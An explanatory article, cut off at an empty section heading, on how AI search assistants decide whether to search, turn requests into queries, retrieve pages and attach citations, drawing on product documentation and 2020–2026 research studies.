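# AI Search: How Assistants Write Queries, Fetch Pages and Compose Answers and Lists of Links

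## What happens between a request and its links

An AI search assistant is a product in which a language model searches the web and writes an answer, or a list, with links. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok and DeepSeek all offer one, and Google has built two into its search engine, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Several steps lie between a user's request and the links that come back. Users don't see most of these steps, and each can go wrong on its own. For example, a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence before it, or the search may find a page that would have answered the question but that never reaches the user.

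### Search engines and language models

A search engine crawls, indexes and ranks web pages. Its crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads the pages it finds. The engine keeps a searchable copy of them in its index, which, like the index of a book, lists the pages that contain each word. The engine can then answer a query without rereading the web, but it can't return a page that isn't in the index. It ranks the matching pages using signals such as how well a page fits the query and which other sites link to it, then gives the user a list of pages to read.

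Developers train a language model, by contrast, on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, then train it further to answer requests. What it learns is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, meaning information the model can use without looking anything up.

Parametric knowledge stops where the training data stops. A model whose data ends in January has no information about a product released in March, and may not detect that this information is missing. The parameters also don't record which page each fact came from. When a user asks for a reference, a model relying on its parameters generates likely text, as it does for any other answer, so the web address may look right but not lead to a page.

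Connecting a model to a search engine lets it use pages newer than its training data and lets the reader check those pages. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, and Google also calls it grounding. Google tells website owners that its ordinary ranking systems fetch pages from the search index, and its AI systems then go through those pages and write a response with links to them. To be eligible, a page must be in Google's index and able to appear in ordinary search results with a snippet.

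### The steps in order

A language model only produces text, so it cannot reach the web by itself. It works within a harness, the instructions and software that specify which tools the model has and when to use them. When the model writes a search request in an agreed format, the software runs the search and adds the results to the context window, which is the text the model can read at once. The model then continues writing with those results available.

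| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | The request, the conversation so far, the harness's instructions | A search, or an answer from parametric knowledge |
| Write queries | The request and the conversation | One or more short queries, sometimes several at once (query fan-out) |
| Retrieve and rank | A query | An ordered list of retrieved pages, often with some of their text |
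| Open pages | An address | The text of the page, if the site allows it |
| Select text | Pages, often long ones | The passages that enter the context window |
| Write | Those passages plus parametric knowledge | An answer or a list |
| Attach links | The answer and the retrieved pages | Cited pages, the ones the user sees as sources |

Assistants do not always take every step once and in order. Some skip opening pages and work from the text that arrives with the search results. Others repeat the middle steps, using what one search found to word the next. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, gives one to three searches as typical for a single fact and ten or more for comparisons. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) follows real searches on four chatbots and divides the process into only three stages: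 deciding to search, writing queries and writing the response. A finer division helps with diagnosing failures. If the right report is missing from a list, the queries may have been poor, the index may lack the report, or the model may have had it in the context window and not chosen it, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

Errors at one step also affect later steps. If a page drops out at the third step, even a careful writer at the sixth can't recover it and can only say that the evidence is missing.

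### One search, block by block

Anthropic publishes a short example of what a developer receives through the API, the interface through which developers call a model. The API can behave differently from the consumer app. The example is a search for the birth date of Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, and it has one query, one retrieved page and one cited page.

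The response opens with a block of ordinary text, where the model writes that it will look up when Shannon was born. This sentence is the only part of the decision to search that a developer sees. A tool-use block follows, with the name of the web search tool and the keyword query "claude shannon birth date".

The third block comes from the search system, not the model. It lists one result, Wikipedia's article on Shannon, with its address, title, date of last update and encrypted content. Developers can't read the encrypted content, but to continue the conversation they must send it back unchanged so that the API can decrypt it and restore the results to the model's context. So even in this simple example, an outsider can tell which page the search returned, but not exactly which text the model received.

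The answer then begins with a few words of lead-in, followed by a text block with the statement that Shannon "was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan". A citation attached to that block contains the address and title of the Wikipedia article and an excerpt from it. At the end is a usage record showing one search.

The model didn't open any pages in this trace. It worked from what the search returned, and fetching a whole page requires a separate tool. Anthropic caps excerpts at 150 characters, and this one contains the opening words of the article, including Shannon's dates of birth and death, but ends before any mention of Petoskey. The article gives the birthplace later, but a reader who checks only the excerpt can confirm only half of the sentence.

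The example is also slightly artificial, because the same guide lists established facts among the things Claude answers without searching. In an ordinary conversation, Claude might well give the date from its training, without a link.

### A harder request

Unlike a question about Shannon's birthday, many requests have no single right answer and no famous page that answers them. An invented example is "Find independent tests of heat pumps in very cold weather and give me the links."

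A heat pump warms a house by drawing heat from outside, usually from the air, and this gets harder as the air gets colder. Someone in a cold place therefore has good reason to want figures that don't come from the seller. But almost every word of the request needs interpreting. "Independent" rules out a manufacturer's brochure, but it may or may not rule out a university laboratory whose tests the manufacturer paid for. "Very cold" could mean −15 °C or −30 °C. "Tests" might cover laboratory measurements, field trials in occupied houses and perhaps a journalist's account of using a borrowed unit for a winter. The best reports may not contain the phrase "very cold weather" and are more likely to give a temperature and a coefficient of performance, the ratio of heat delivered to electricity used.

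Here the links matter more than any prose around them. To choose them properly, an assistant would have to search more than once, open the reports to see who ran each test and at what temperature, and leave out those that don't fit the request. A model could instead write a list from memory in seconds, with plausible titles and addresses. That list could look much the same as the researched one, and the user would have to click the links to find out which of them exist.

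### Four forms of product

The response depends partly on where the user types the request. Google's ordinary search box may return an AI Overview, a summary that a model writes and Google places above the usual ranked results, even if the user didn't ask for one. Google said in June 2026 that more than 2.5 billion people see these summaries each month, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026).

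Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok reply in prose with links and show no ranked list underneath. They take follow-up questions and can draw on the earlier conversation when they write queries. Google's AI Mode also belongs in this group. It has its own tab beside Images and Videos, according to *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026), and breaks a request into many related searches before it writes one response.

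At Google, these two forms are merging. In May 2026, gihyo.jp (2026) quoted Google's Robby Stein announcing that a follow-up question to an AI Overview now leads into AI Mode, on desktop and mobile worldwide. By late August, some Overviews were expanding on the results page and pushing the ordinary links down. In *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, Schwartz (2026) likened this behavior to AI Mode. In November, Haynes (2026) wrote in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that both features and traditional search were becoming one product. Older studies of AI Overviews measured the feature before these changes.

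A research agent repeats the same steps many more times. It works for minutes rather than seconds, reads a large number of pages and returns a report with citations throughout. Google launched one in December 2024 and OpenAI another in February 2025, both called Deep Research. This may be excessive for the heat-pump request, since the user asked for links and would get them scattered through an essay.

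The remaining form is a page of links that a model has sorted. Google launched an experiment of this kind, Web Guide, on July 24, 2025 (9to5Google, *Google ‘Web Guide’ lab uses AI to organize the Search results page*, 2025). The page has headings, each with a short summary and about two links, and a button for more. According to Google's *Web Guide*, a custom version of Gemini, the company's language model, interprets the query and the pages, and the system sends several related searches at once. Google had tried something similar before. Its 2024 help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes results "Organized with AI" into topics for users in the United States.

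Web Guide began under the "Web" tab. In December 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Guide Expands To All Tab Officially (Opt In Still Needed)* (2025) reported that it had officially reached the main "All" tab for people who had opted in. Google said in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* that it had made Web Guide twice as fast. On September 20, 2026, it was still an opt-in beta. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Web Guide Bug*, found that the button for returning to classic search just reloaded the same page, and remarked that most searchers don't use Web Guide. Few people have switched on the form that best fits a request for links, so most will ask a chatbot and get whatever list it composes.

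### From a fixed index to the live web

The term retrieval-augmented generation comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a text-writing model to an index of Wikipedia passages. For each question, the system fetched the passages that seemed closest and used them as additional input to write an answer. The attraction was that swapping the index for one from a different year changed the answers accordingly, without retraining the model. But the index was a fixed copy of one website, and the system did not choose whether to search or how to word a query.

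WebGPT, which OpenAI presented in December 2021, did both of those things on the live web. It was a version of the language model GPT-3 that used a text-only browser to send queries, follow links and collect quotations to cite in its answer. Amani and colleagues count it among the early systems that learned to browse by imitation, in this case by imitating people using the same browser. More recent systems learn the whole loop by reinforcement learning, in which training rewards behavior that leads to good results. Amani and colleagues point out that good overall results may not show whether a system reasoned soundly at each step or just happened to reach the right answer.

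Consumer products began to appear within about a year of WebGPT. Perplexity opened its answer engine in December 2022, and Microsoft released Bing Chat, which combined an OpenAI model with the Bing search engine, in February 2023. Google began showing AI Overviews to users in the United States in May 2024. ChatGPT search launched on October 31, 2024, at first for paying subscribers and people on the waiting list for a prototype. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), access expanded to all logged-in users on December 16 and to everyone, without an account, on February 5, 2025. OpenAI relied on outside search providers and on material supplied directly by publishers, so the company that writes the answer need not be the one that ranked the pages.

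AI Mode expanded in a similar way. According to PPC Land, it started in March 2025 as an experiment for subscribers to a paid Google plan, opened to all US users on May 20 and reached over 40 more countries that October. Google says it has since passed a billion monthly users.

Amani and colleagues have the best evidence on how often chatbots search the web, because they worked from people's own chat histories. They recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who obtained their histories using their right under European data protection law and donated 171,264 conversations in all. The share of replies that involved a web search rose over time on all four platforms, rapidly on Grok and sharply on DeepSeek from early 2026. By then, searches made up nearly all tool use on ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, while Claude still used other tools a fair amount.

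Over the whole period, ChatGPT searched the web in about 6 percent of turns (42,273 of 690,754), and Claude in under 3 percent. A turn is one prompt and its reply. These figures understate current use because they include older conversations, from when searching was rarer. The histories also came from people recruited through a crowd-work site, who may not chat the way everyone else does.

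## Deciding whether to search

A chat assistant can answer many requests with or without the web, and the model decides whether to search. It receives the user's request, the harness's instructions and a description of the search tool, then writes either a search request or the start of an answer. Because the model has no list of what it has learned to check the request against, its decision is a guess, shaped by training and the instructions, about whether it has learned enough to answer.

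An assistant that searches too little gives confident answers from old or missing knowledge. Searching too much takes extra time and money and can bring in irrelevant pages. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) covers three questions about any use of a tool: whether it is necessary, whether it improves the answer, and whether the improvement is worth the cost. Published evidence on web search covers the first two questions better than the third.

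### Instructions to chat assistants

According to Anthropic's guide for developers, Claude searches for news, current prices and scores, and details of organizations, people or products that may have changed. It also searches whenever the user asks it to look something up. It answers directly for questions about established facts, mathematics or coding concepts, and for creative writing, small talk and analysis of text already in the conversation. These examples mostly separate things that change from things that don't. The results of a ten-year-old field trial of heat pumps fit neither group well, because they won't change but the model may never have learned them. The guide does mention information "outside its training data" as a reason to search, but the model has to recognize that the information is missing. Developers can write instructions that make Claude search more or less readily.

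OpenAI's instructions are known mainly from copies that outsiders extracted and posted online. Amani and colleagues reprint the search rules for three models. Under its rules, o4-mini, an older reasoning model, should err on the side of "over-browsing" and search even for a bare term such as "Apple" if the subject might be in the news. The rules for GPT-5.3-chat are longer and more orderly, with nine kinds of trigger and a list of cases where searching wouldn't help, such as greetings and translation. The heat-pump request from the previous section would meet at least two of the nine, because the user asks for links and the purchase is expensive.

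### Google's rule for AI Overviews

Google's search engine looks up every query in its index, so Google only has to decide whether to place a written summary above the results. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions for showing one: the summary should add something to what people already get from Search, and Google's systems should have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to keep Overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. Overviews may also be missing for breaking news and for odd queries about which the web has little good information. When AI Mode launched as an experiment, it similarly returned ordinary links if confidence was low.

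A chatbot that doesn't search answers from what it learned in training. If that information is out of date, the user is worse off than when Google omits a summary, because Google still returns web pages.

Google doesn't publish its thresholds for showing AI Overviews. Its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, used to say that Overviews "often don't trigger", but the rewritten version leaves this out. The decision depends partly on users' behavior. Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, told CNN that the system tries an Overview for certain kinds of questions, checks whether people click on it or otherwise engage with it, and stops showing it if they don't. It then applies the result to similar queries, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement*. When CNN's interviewer asked whether someone who regularly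 ignores Overviews will see fewer of them, Stein didn't quite answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Personalizing Some AI Overviews & AI Mode Answers* (2026) quotes him as saying that Google is "personalizing some of these experiences", and his example was showing more videos to people who click on videos.

### The same 1,000 prompts on four models

The first of two parts of the study by Amani and colleagues uses conversations donated by 310 users of ChatGPT and about a hundred each of Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Requests about travel, weather and shopping led to searches most often, while those about programming, mathematics and language were among the least likely to. Reasoning models searched more than others. But people ask different things on different platforms, so the donated conversations can't show whether one model would search more than another given the same requests.

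The researchers took 1,000 prompts from the ChatGPT conversations and sent them all to one model from each company through its API. ChatGPT had originally searched the web for 500 of them. Each prompt was the first message of a conversation, so no earlier context was missing, and the researchers left out prompts containing personal information. Another language model then scored the replies from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and relevance. When a model had searched, the researchers ran the same prompt again with search switched off.

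| Model | Prompts searched, out of 1,000 | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off | Factuality on prompts it did not search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Claude searched for almost six times as many prompts as GPT-5.3-chat. These results don't show how often either model searches in everyday use, because half the prompts came from conversations in which ChatGPT had searched, a far larger share than in ordinary chat. The API also differs from the app. Claude had the lowest search rate of the four platforms in the donated conversations, but it has the highest here. GPT-5.3-chat did not search for at least 360 of the 500 prompts for which ChatGPT had originally searched. Those original replies came from various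 models, and some users may have turned search on manually.

Amani and colleagues swapped the search rules of three OpenAI models to find out how much the instructions matter. The table shows how many prompts, again out of 1,000, led to a search.

| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's rules | With GPT-4.1-mini's rules | With o4-mini's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
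| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

With GPT-5.3-chat's rules, o4-mini's searches fell substantially, from 634 to 478, but it still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat did with the same rules. Giving GPT-5.3-chat o4-mini's insistent wording raised its searches only from 140 to 169. Among these three models, then, search frequency depends more on the model than on the instructions. The test didn't cover other companies' models, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5.3-chat could still come largely from their instructions.

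### Whether searching improved the answers

Search raised factuality for three of the four models, by 0.69 points for GPT-5.3-chat, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.51 for Grok. GPT-5.3-chat's completeness score also rose, from 2.56 to 3.52. Claude's factuality fell by 0.12 and its relevance by about the same amount, while its completeness rose slightly.

One possible reason is that Claude searched for so many prompts, including some that probably didn't need it, which would dilute any benefit. This can't be the whole explanation, since Grok searched for nearly as many and gained half a point. The models' scores also cover different sets of prompts, because each model chose when to search. Comparing all four on the prompts that every model searched would be a fairer test.

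Amani and colleagues also found that all four models scored higher on the prompts they didn't search, and conclude that the models are quite good at judging when parametric knowledge is enough. The scores fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if the unsearched prompts were easier. A request to write a poem or translate a paragraph gives a model few chances to state a false fact, and the judge was instructed to score creative requests on internal consistency instead of truth. Amani and colleagues didn't run the reverse of their experiment, which would force a search on the unsearched prompts to see whether the answers improve. If they did improve, the decision not to search would have been a mistake, even if the original scores were high.

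The judge's prompt contained the user's request and the reply, but no correct answer to compare the reply against. Amani and colleagues used a different judge, with web search, to check individual claims, but they don't mention web access for this one. Without it, the judge would have had to rely on its training and might have marked down a correct reply about something recent. That would make search look less useful than it is.

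Three of the researchers also scored 30 replies by hand. On factuality, the judge came within one point of their median score 67 percent of the time and was off by two or more points on the five-point scale the rest of the time. The humans were within a point of each other 87 percent of the time, but a statistic that corrects for chance put their agreement on factuality at almost zero. Amani and colleagues say this can happen when raters differ consistently, for example when one always scores a little lower. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes most random error but not systematic error. The gains of half a point or more are probably real, but Claude's drop of 0.12 is too small to be strong evidence of a decline.

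### Questions with known answers

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) avoided some of these problems with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about details in news stories from November 17 and 18, 2025, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as the researchers knew, the models' training data ended before those dates. The other half were general knowledge questions. Every question had a "not enough information" option, so a model could search, answer or decline.

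GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90 percent of the news questions and for only 2 of the 200 general ones. On the news questions, searching raised the share of correct answers from 37 to 83 percent for GPT-5 mini and from 24 to 83 percent for Grok 4 Fast. These results are better evidence of good judgment than high scores on prompts the models answered without searching, because the researchers decided in advance which questions called for a search.

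Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, did worse. It failed to search for 152 of 191 news questions, and on 90 of those it picked "not enough information" although it had a search tool. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. It may have detected that it lacked information and not acted on that, or it may just tend to decline. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found another sign that a model's judgment of whether it needs a tool can differ from what it does. The study used arithmetic and general questions and covered tools of any kind. When models first had to say whether a tool was necessary, their use of tools changed on up to nearly half the questions.

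GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast also searched more often when a news question contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". They searched for 98 to 99 percent of the questions with a time cue and 77 to 82 percent of those without one, although all the questions came from the same two days of news. What may look like a model recognizing the limits of its knowledge is therefore partly a reaction to particular words.

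The study is small and preliminary. Each model answered each question once, and the researchers could not reliably detect searches by two of the five models. The instruction to search only for current or obscure information was meant for all five, but GPT-5 mini never received it. Some of the questions were guessable, since models that answered without searching were right at least 69 percent of the time.

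*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing context. The problem was worst in reasoning models, with noisy search results, and in long conversations, where one search tended to lead to more. Models declined more often when the search results contained evidence against an answer.

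### How often Google shows an AI Overview

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) give the most detailed count of how often Google shows AI Overviews, in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, they collected trending queries in 19 categories from the US version of Google Trends. An automated browser on a server in Virginia, with no cookies or search history, typed each query into Google and checked the results page for the "AI Overview" label. Of the 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7 percent) returned an Overview. Counting repeated queries only once raises the figure to 16.0 percent.

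The form of the query made the largest difference. Queries that began with a question word such as "how", "who" or "is" got an Overview 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for other queries. The rate was 84.3 percent for queries starting with "how" but only 39.8 percent for those starting with "did". Even among queries that weren't questions, longer ones got Overviews more often, up to 38.7 percent of the time for those with six words or more. The heat-pump request would belong in this group, since it starts with "Find" and has 15 words.

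Overviews appeared at low rates for political topics, 7.5 percent for Politics and 9.6 percent for Law & Government. Xu and colleagues suggest that this reflects undisclosed editorial discretion at Google. That is possible, and Google says it holds Overviews back on sensitive topics. But the rates were about as low for Sports (9.8 percent) and Climate (7.4 percent), and few people would call sports results sensitive. Trending political queries are also likely to concern breaking news, for which Google says an Overview may not appear. The rate for Health, where errors can do real harm, was 26.6 percent. Isolating the effect of topic would require comparing political queries with other queries of the same form and length.

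The overall rate of 13.7 percent doesn't apply to Google searches in general. More than half the queries were about sports, and trending queries leave out the ordinary, less urgent questions for which a summary may be most useful. The researchers used one location in the United States and a browser with no history, so they would also have missed any personalization.

### What the user sees

On Google, rewording a query can make the AI summary appear or disappear, but the results come from the web either way. In a chatbot, a similar change can determine whether the answer comes from the model's memory or from a web search. A chatbot may answer "How well do heat pumps work in the cold?" from memory, but adding "the latest" before "heat pumps" makes a search more likely. Both answers can be worded with equal confidence.

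Links are the main visible difference. Google labels its summaries "AI Overview", and all those that Xu and colleagues collected cited at least one page. Users can't turn the feature off, but after searching they can select Google's "Web" filter, which shows only text links. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT reply that used the web "may include citations", and a Sources button, when available, opens a list of cited sources and other relevant links. Developers using Claude's API get a clearer record, as in the Shannon example.

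A chatbot reply without links probably came from memory, though there may be exceptions. A link doesn't prove that the chatbot searched, because a model can also write links from memory. Asking for a search outright is safer. Anthropic's list and GPT-5.3-chat's instructions both include such a request among the reasons to search, and ChatGPT users can also select Search from the tools menu before sending the question.

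## Turning a request into search queries

Once a model decides to search, it has to write a query. The user's own words are often unsuitable because people explain things to a chatbot in whole sentences, sometimes over several messages. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, nearly 80 percent of prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries the assistants wrote had fewer than 15. Those queries were still longer than the two to four words that people typically type into a search engine. To shorten a request this much, the model has to leave things out, and it may also add words of its own. These omissions and additions affect which pages the search can find.

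### Four operations

Assistants turn a request into search queries using four operations, often in combination. The table shows invented queries for each operation, based on the heat-pump request. COP stands for coefficient of performance.

| Operation | What happens | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | The model replaces the user's words with likelier search terms | "cold climate heat pump field test COP −20 °C" |
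| Splitting | The model divides the request into smaller questions | Who tests heat pumps without payment from manufacturers? How much efficiency do they lose at −20 °C? |
| Parallel fan-out | The software sends several queries at once | "heat pump laboratory test −20 °C", "heat pump field trial occupied homes winter" |
| Follow-up | The model uses the first results to word the next query | The name of a test institute found in the first results, plus "heat pump report" |

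Splitting a request into several questions is independent of fan-out, which means sending several queries at once. A model could split a request into three questions and search for them one at a time, or send three wordings of a single question together. Sending queries together saves time, but the model can't use the results of one to write another.

OpenAI's help page gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". This query replaces "the latest" with a year and "cancer" with "immunotherapy", which means treatment that works through the immune system. After reviewing the results, ChatGPT may send a narrower query such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, an experimental drug that targets CCR8, so ChatGPT presumably found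 the name in the first results. If it had sent all its queries at once, it would have needed to know the name from training to search for it.

Google defines query fan-out as a set of concurrent, related queries that the model generates to get more information. For a question about fixing a weedy lawn, its examples are a search for the best herbicides, one for ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". The first two look for competing solutions, not parts of the original question, and the third is about prevention, which the user didn't ask about but may well want.

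For shopping requests, ChatGPT may combine a follow-up with fan-out. According to Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT first runs one rewritten query to build a list of candidate products, then a separate search for each product's specifications, reviews and price. Resoneo, the marketing consultancy whose co-founder wrote the article, inferred this partly by examining ChatGPT's code and partly by asking ChatGPT about its own tools. If the account is right, ChatGPT doesn't run a separate search for a product missing from the first list.

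### Learning from people's searches

Learning to predict text gives a language model little practice in using a search engine. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search by imitating people. People recorded about 6,000 demonstrations in a text-only browser, 92 percent of them for questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The researchers then trained GPT-3 to issue the command that a person had issued in the same situation, including the wording of each query.

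A model that only imitates people is unlikely to do much better than they do, so the researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers, and trained a separate model to predict these choices. The best version of WebGPT made 64 attempts at each question and returned the answer that the separate model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time.

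This version of WebGPT had learned to search entirely by imitation. Choosing among 64 attempts gave it more chances to search well, but didn't change how it wrote queries. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which could have changed the queries themselves, but it helped less. People preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the plain imitation model 58 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the imitation model with 64 attempts.

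### Learning from right and wrong answers

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, did without human searches. They took questions with known short answers and let the model find out by trial and error which searches helped. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model receives a question and brief instructions to reason first, search as often as it likes and then answer.
2. When the model writes a marker that ends a search request, the software extracts the query and looks it up in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
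3. The software adds the three closest passages to the text, and the model continues. It can search again until it gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions.
4. A program compares the answer with the correct one. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of successful attempts, including the queries, becomes more likely. It ignores the retrieved passages, because the model didn't write them.

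A way of searching becomes more common only because attempts that used it tended to end in right answers, since nobody grades the queries themselves. Ignoring the retrieved passages in step 5 raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 34.3 to 43.1 percent.

One of the questions was where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A version of the model trained without search misidentified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 searched for "Curious fragrance information", found that the singer was Britney Spears, and then searched for "Britney Spears birthplace". This returned the answer, McComb, Mississippi, but the model still ran a third search for the town's location. Jin and colleagues describe this as the model verifying its own conclusion. That may be right, but the reward didn't depend on the number of searches, so the model wasn't penalized for an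 extra one.

The 43.1 percent is for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model of the same size that searched once with the original question, without this training, averaged 30.4 percent. Better queries may account for only part of this large improvement, because training on thousands of questions also teaches a model to give short answers in the form that the exact-match test accepts. The researchers report no comparison with a model that received the same training but always searched with the original question, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the queries.

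Exact matching can also penalize a good search. When asked for the title of the debut album by the rock band Weezer, the model found a passage stating that the album was self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". It correctly answered "Weezer", but the answer key had "The Blue Album". Jin and colleagues therefore list this as a failure and suggest that irrelevant passages may have misled the model, although the passage it found was relevant.

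### Rewarding the queries as well

*HindSearch* (2026) describes the Search-R1 recipe as a common starting point for later work. Some of that work also rewards the individual steps of a search, because a reward for the final answer gives little information about how the model got there. *ARBOR* (2026) has an example of two attempts that reach the same answer, one with much more efficient searches than the other. Under GRPO, a popular training method that Jin and colleagues also tried, the model makes several attempts at each question, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt gets the same reward, none differs from the average and the algorithm has nothing to learn from, even if some of the searches were far better.

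*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) begins with a mistake caused by one word missing from a query. The question is which actor, born on February 15, 1914, stars in the film *An Annapolis Story*. The model correctly guesses Kevin McCarthy and searches for "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy", but the search returns the American politician of that name, born in 1965, so the model drops the right answer. When "Actor" is added to the query, the search returns the right Kevin McCarthy.

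To catch such mistakes, SmartSearch scores every query for novelty and usefulness. A simple rule gives a query 0 for novelty if too many of the documents it returns appeared in earlier rounds. For usefulness, a second language model judges whether the query was necessary and whether the results contained the information it was meant to find, then explains its judgment. The software uses that explanation to rewrite a poor query, and the search continues from the improved version.

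SmartSearch trains the model in three stages. The model first imitates searches that had both good queries and a correct answer, then learns from pairs of better and worse searches. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning with the query scores included in the reward. Wen and colleagues report that SmartSearch did better overall than earlier methods on four sets of knowledge questions and two web-exploration tasks.

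*AutoSearch* (2026) measures the value of a search more directly. The model writes a provisional answer after each search and is rewarded for any improvement over its best earlier one, measured by overlap with the correct answer.

SmartSearch's judge also receives the correct answer, so both methods depend on questions that have one. The heat-pump request has no single correct answer, since many different lists could satisfy it. Rewarding good searches for open-ended requests therefore requires another way to judge the result, such as the human comparisons used for WebGPT. Both methods come from research systems, and companies may train the models in their consumer products differently.

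### How many queries, and in what order

Amani and colleagues counted the queries in the donated conversations and in their 1,000-prompt API test. The API column below includes only the prompts for which all four models searched, so it compares the models on the same requests.

| Platform | Queries per prompt, conversations | Queries per prompt, API | Order in conversations | Order through the API |
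|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.55 | 4.14 | Several at once | One at a time |
| ChatGPT | 3.07 | 2.12 | Several at once | Several at once |
| DeepSeek | 2.63 | 3.18 | Several at once | One at a time |
| Claude | 1.80 | 2.85 | One at a time | One at a time |

Grok sends the most queries in both settings, but Claude moves from last place to third. Grok and DeepSeek also stop sending queries in parallel when researchers use the API. Amani and colleagues think the different strategies probably come from the harness, whose instructions typically specify how a model may combine queries. The DeepSeek figure for conversations is less certain than the others because the paper reports 4,092 DeepSeek queries in one part but excludes DeepSeek from an analysis in another, on the grounds that its records don't contain the queries.

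The researchers describe Claude's one-at-a-time searches as much deeper than the others. This may be true of its longest searches, but Claude averages 1.80 queries per prompt, so most last only a round or two. The averages also cover older models. Search Engine Land reports that GPT-5.3 Instant typically runs two or three rounds of searches per response, and that GPT-5.4 can run from five to more than ten.

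Many of the words in these queries come from earlier in the conversation. Amani and colleagues attribute 30 percent of the words in first-round queries to the latest prompt and 80 percent to the conversation history, so some words evidently count toward both. Someone who mentions living in Winnipeg and later asks for heat-pump tests might get a search for tests at −30 °C. On Grok, the model's own knowledge contributes about as much as the latest prompt or the history. The attribution is approximate because researchers can't tell whether a model took a word from the conversation or would have chosen it anyway.

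Later queries can also take words from earlier results, as in OpenAI's CHS-114 example. Grok does this to a meaningful extent, but ChatGPT and Claude do it only marginally and still take most new words from the conversation. Many of their follow-up queries may therefore be further attempts at the original request that use little of what the first search found.

Amani and colleagues also conclude that queries become more specific from round to round, for example by adding a date, a place or a name. A language model compared each query with the one before it, and its ratings agreed with human ratings at least 90 percent of the time. However, the measure counts how often a query becomes more specific and subtracts nothing when one becomes vaguer, so a model that alternated between narrow and broad queries would also get a high score.

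### Ninety days of commercial questions

*What Drives AI Citations* (2026) has the most detailed figures on what models add and remove. Chen and Koudas studied why AI search assistants cite some pages and not others, and queries were one part of the explanation. From June 24 to September 21, 2026, their monitoring platform sent the same questions every day to the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Of these questions, 651 were about home internet service in the United States, a market with a few large brands. Another 55 were about software that helps architecture, engineering and construction firms write proposals, a field of small and little-known vendors. The questions produced 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations.

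The study has four parts. In the first, Chen and Koudas downloaded the cited pages and compared each page only with others on the same website, so that a site's popularity wouldn't make its page designs look effective. In the second, they replayed the 651 internet questions through the APIs 13 times over 11 days, ending on October 7, to see the steps before the answer. For ChatGPT, the API returned every query and the ranked list of pages found. For Gemini, it returned the queries and the sources used. Perplexity wasn't part of the replay. In the third part, the researchers turned search off and asked the models which brands and websites they would recommend for each question. In the fourth, they gave the models fixed sets of sources or product descriptions and changed one thing at a time, such as the order of the sources or the brand names.

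The replay took place after the 90 days but seems to represent them fairly. Of the pages ChatGPT cited in the replay, 59 percent had also appeared in the last two weeks of the original answers, compared with a 65 percent repeat rate among those original answers.

The study's main limitation is that it used two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, without the instructions that a consumer app would supply. "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" in this study refer to these models. The questions were in English, about products, and written for companies that use the monitoring platform, so they may not resemble what ordinary users ask.

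### Words kept, dropped and added

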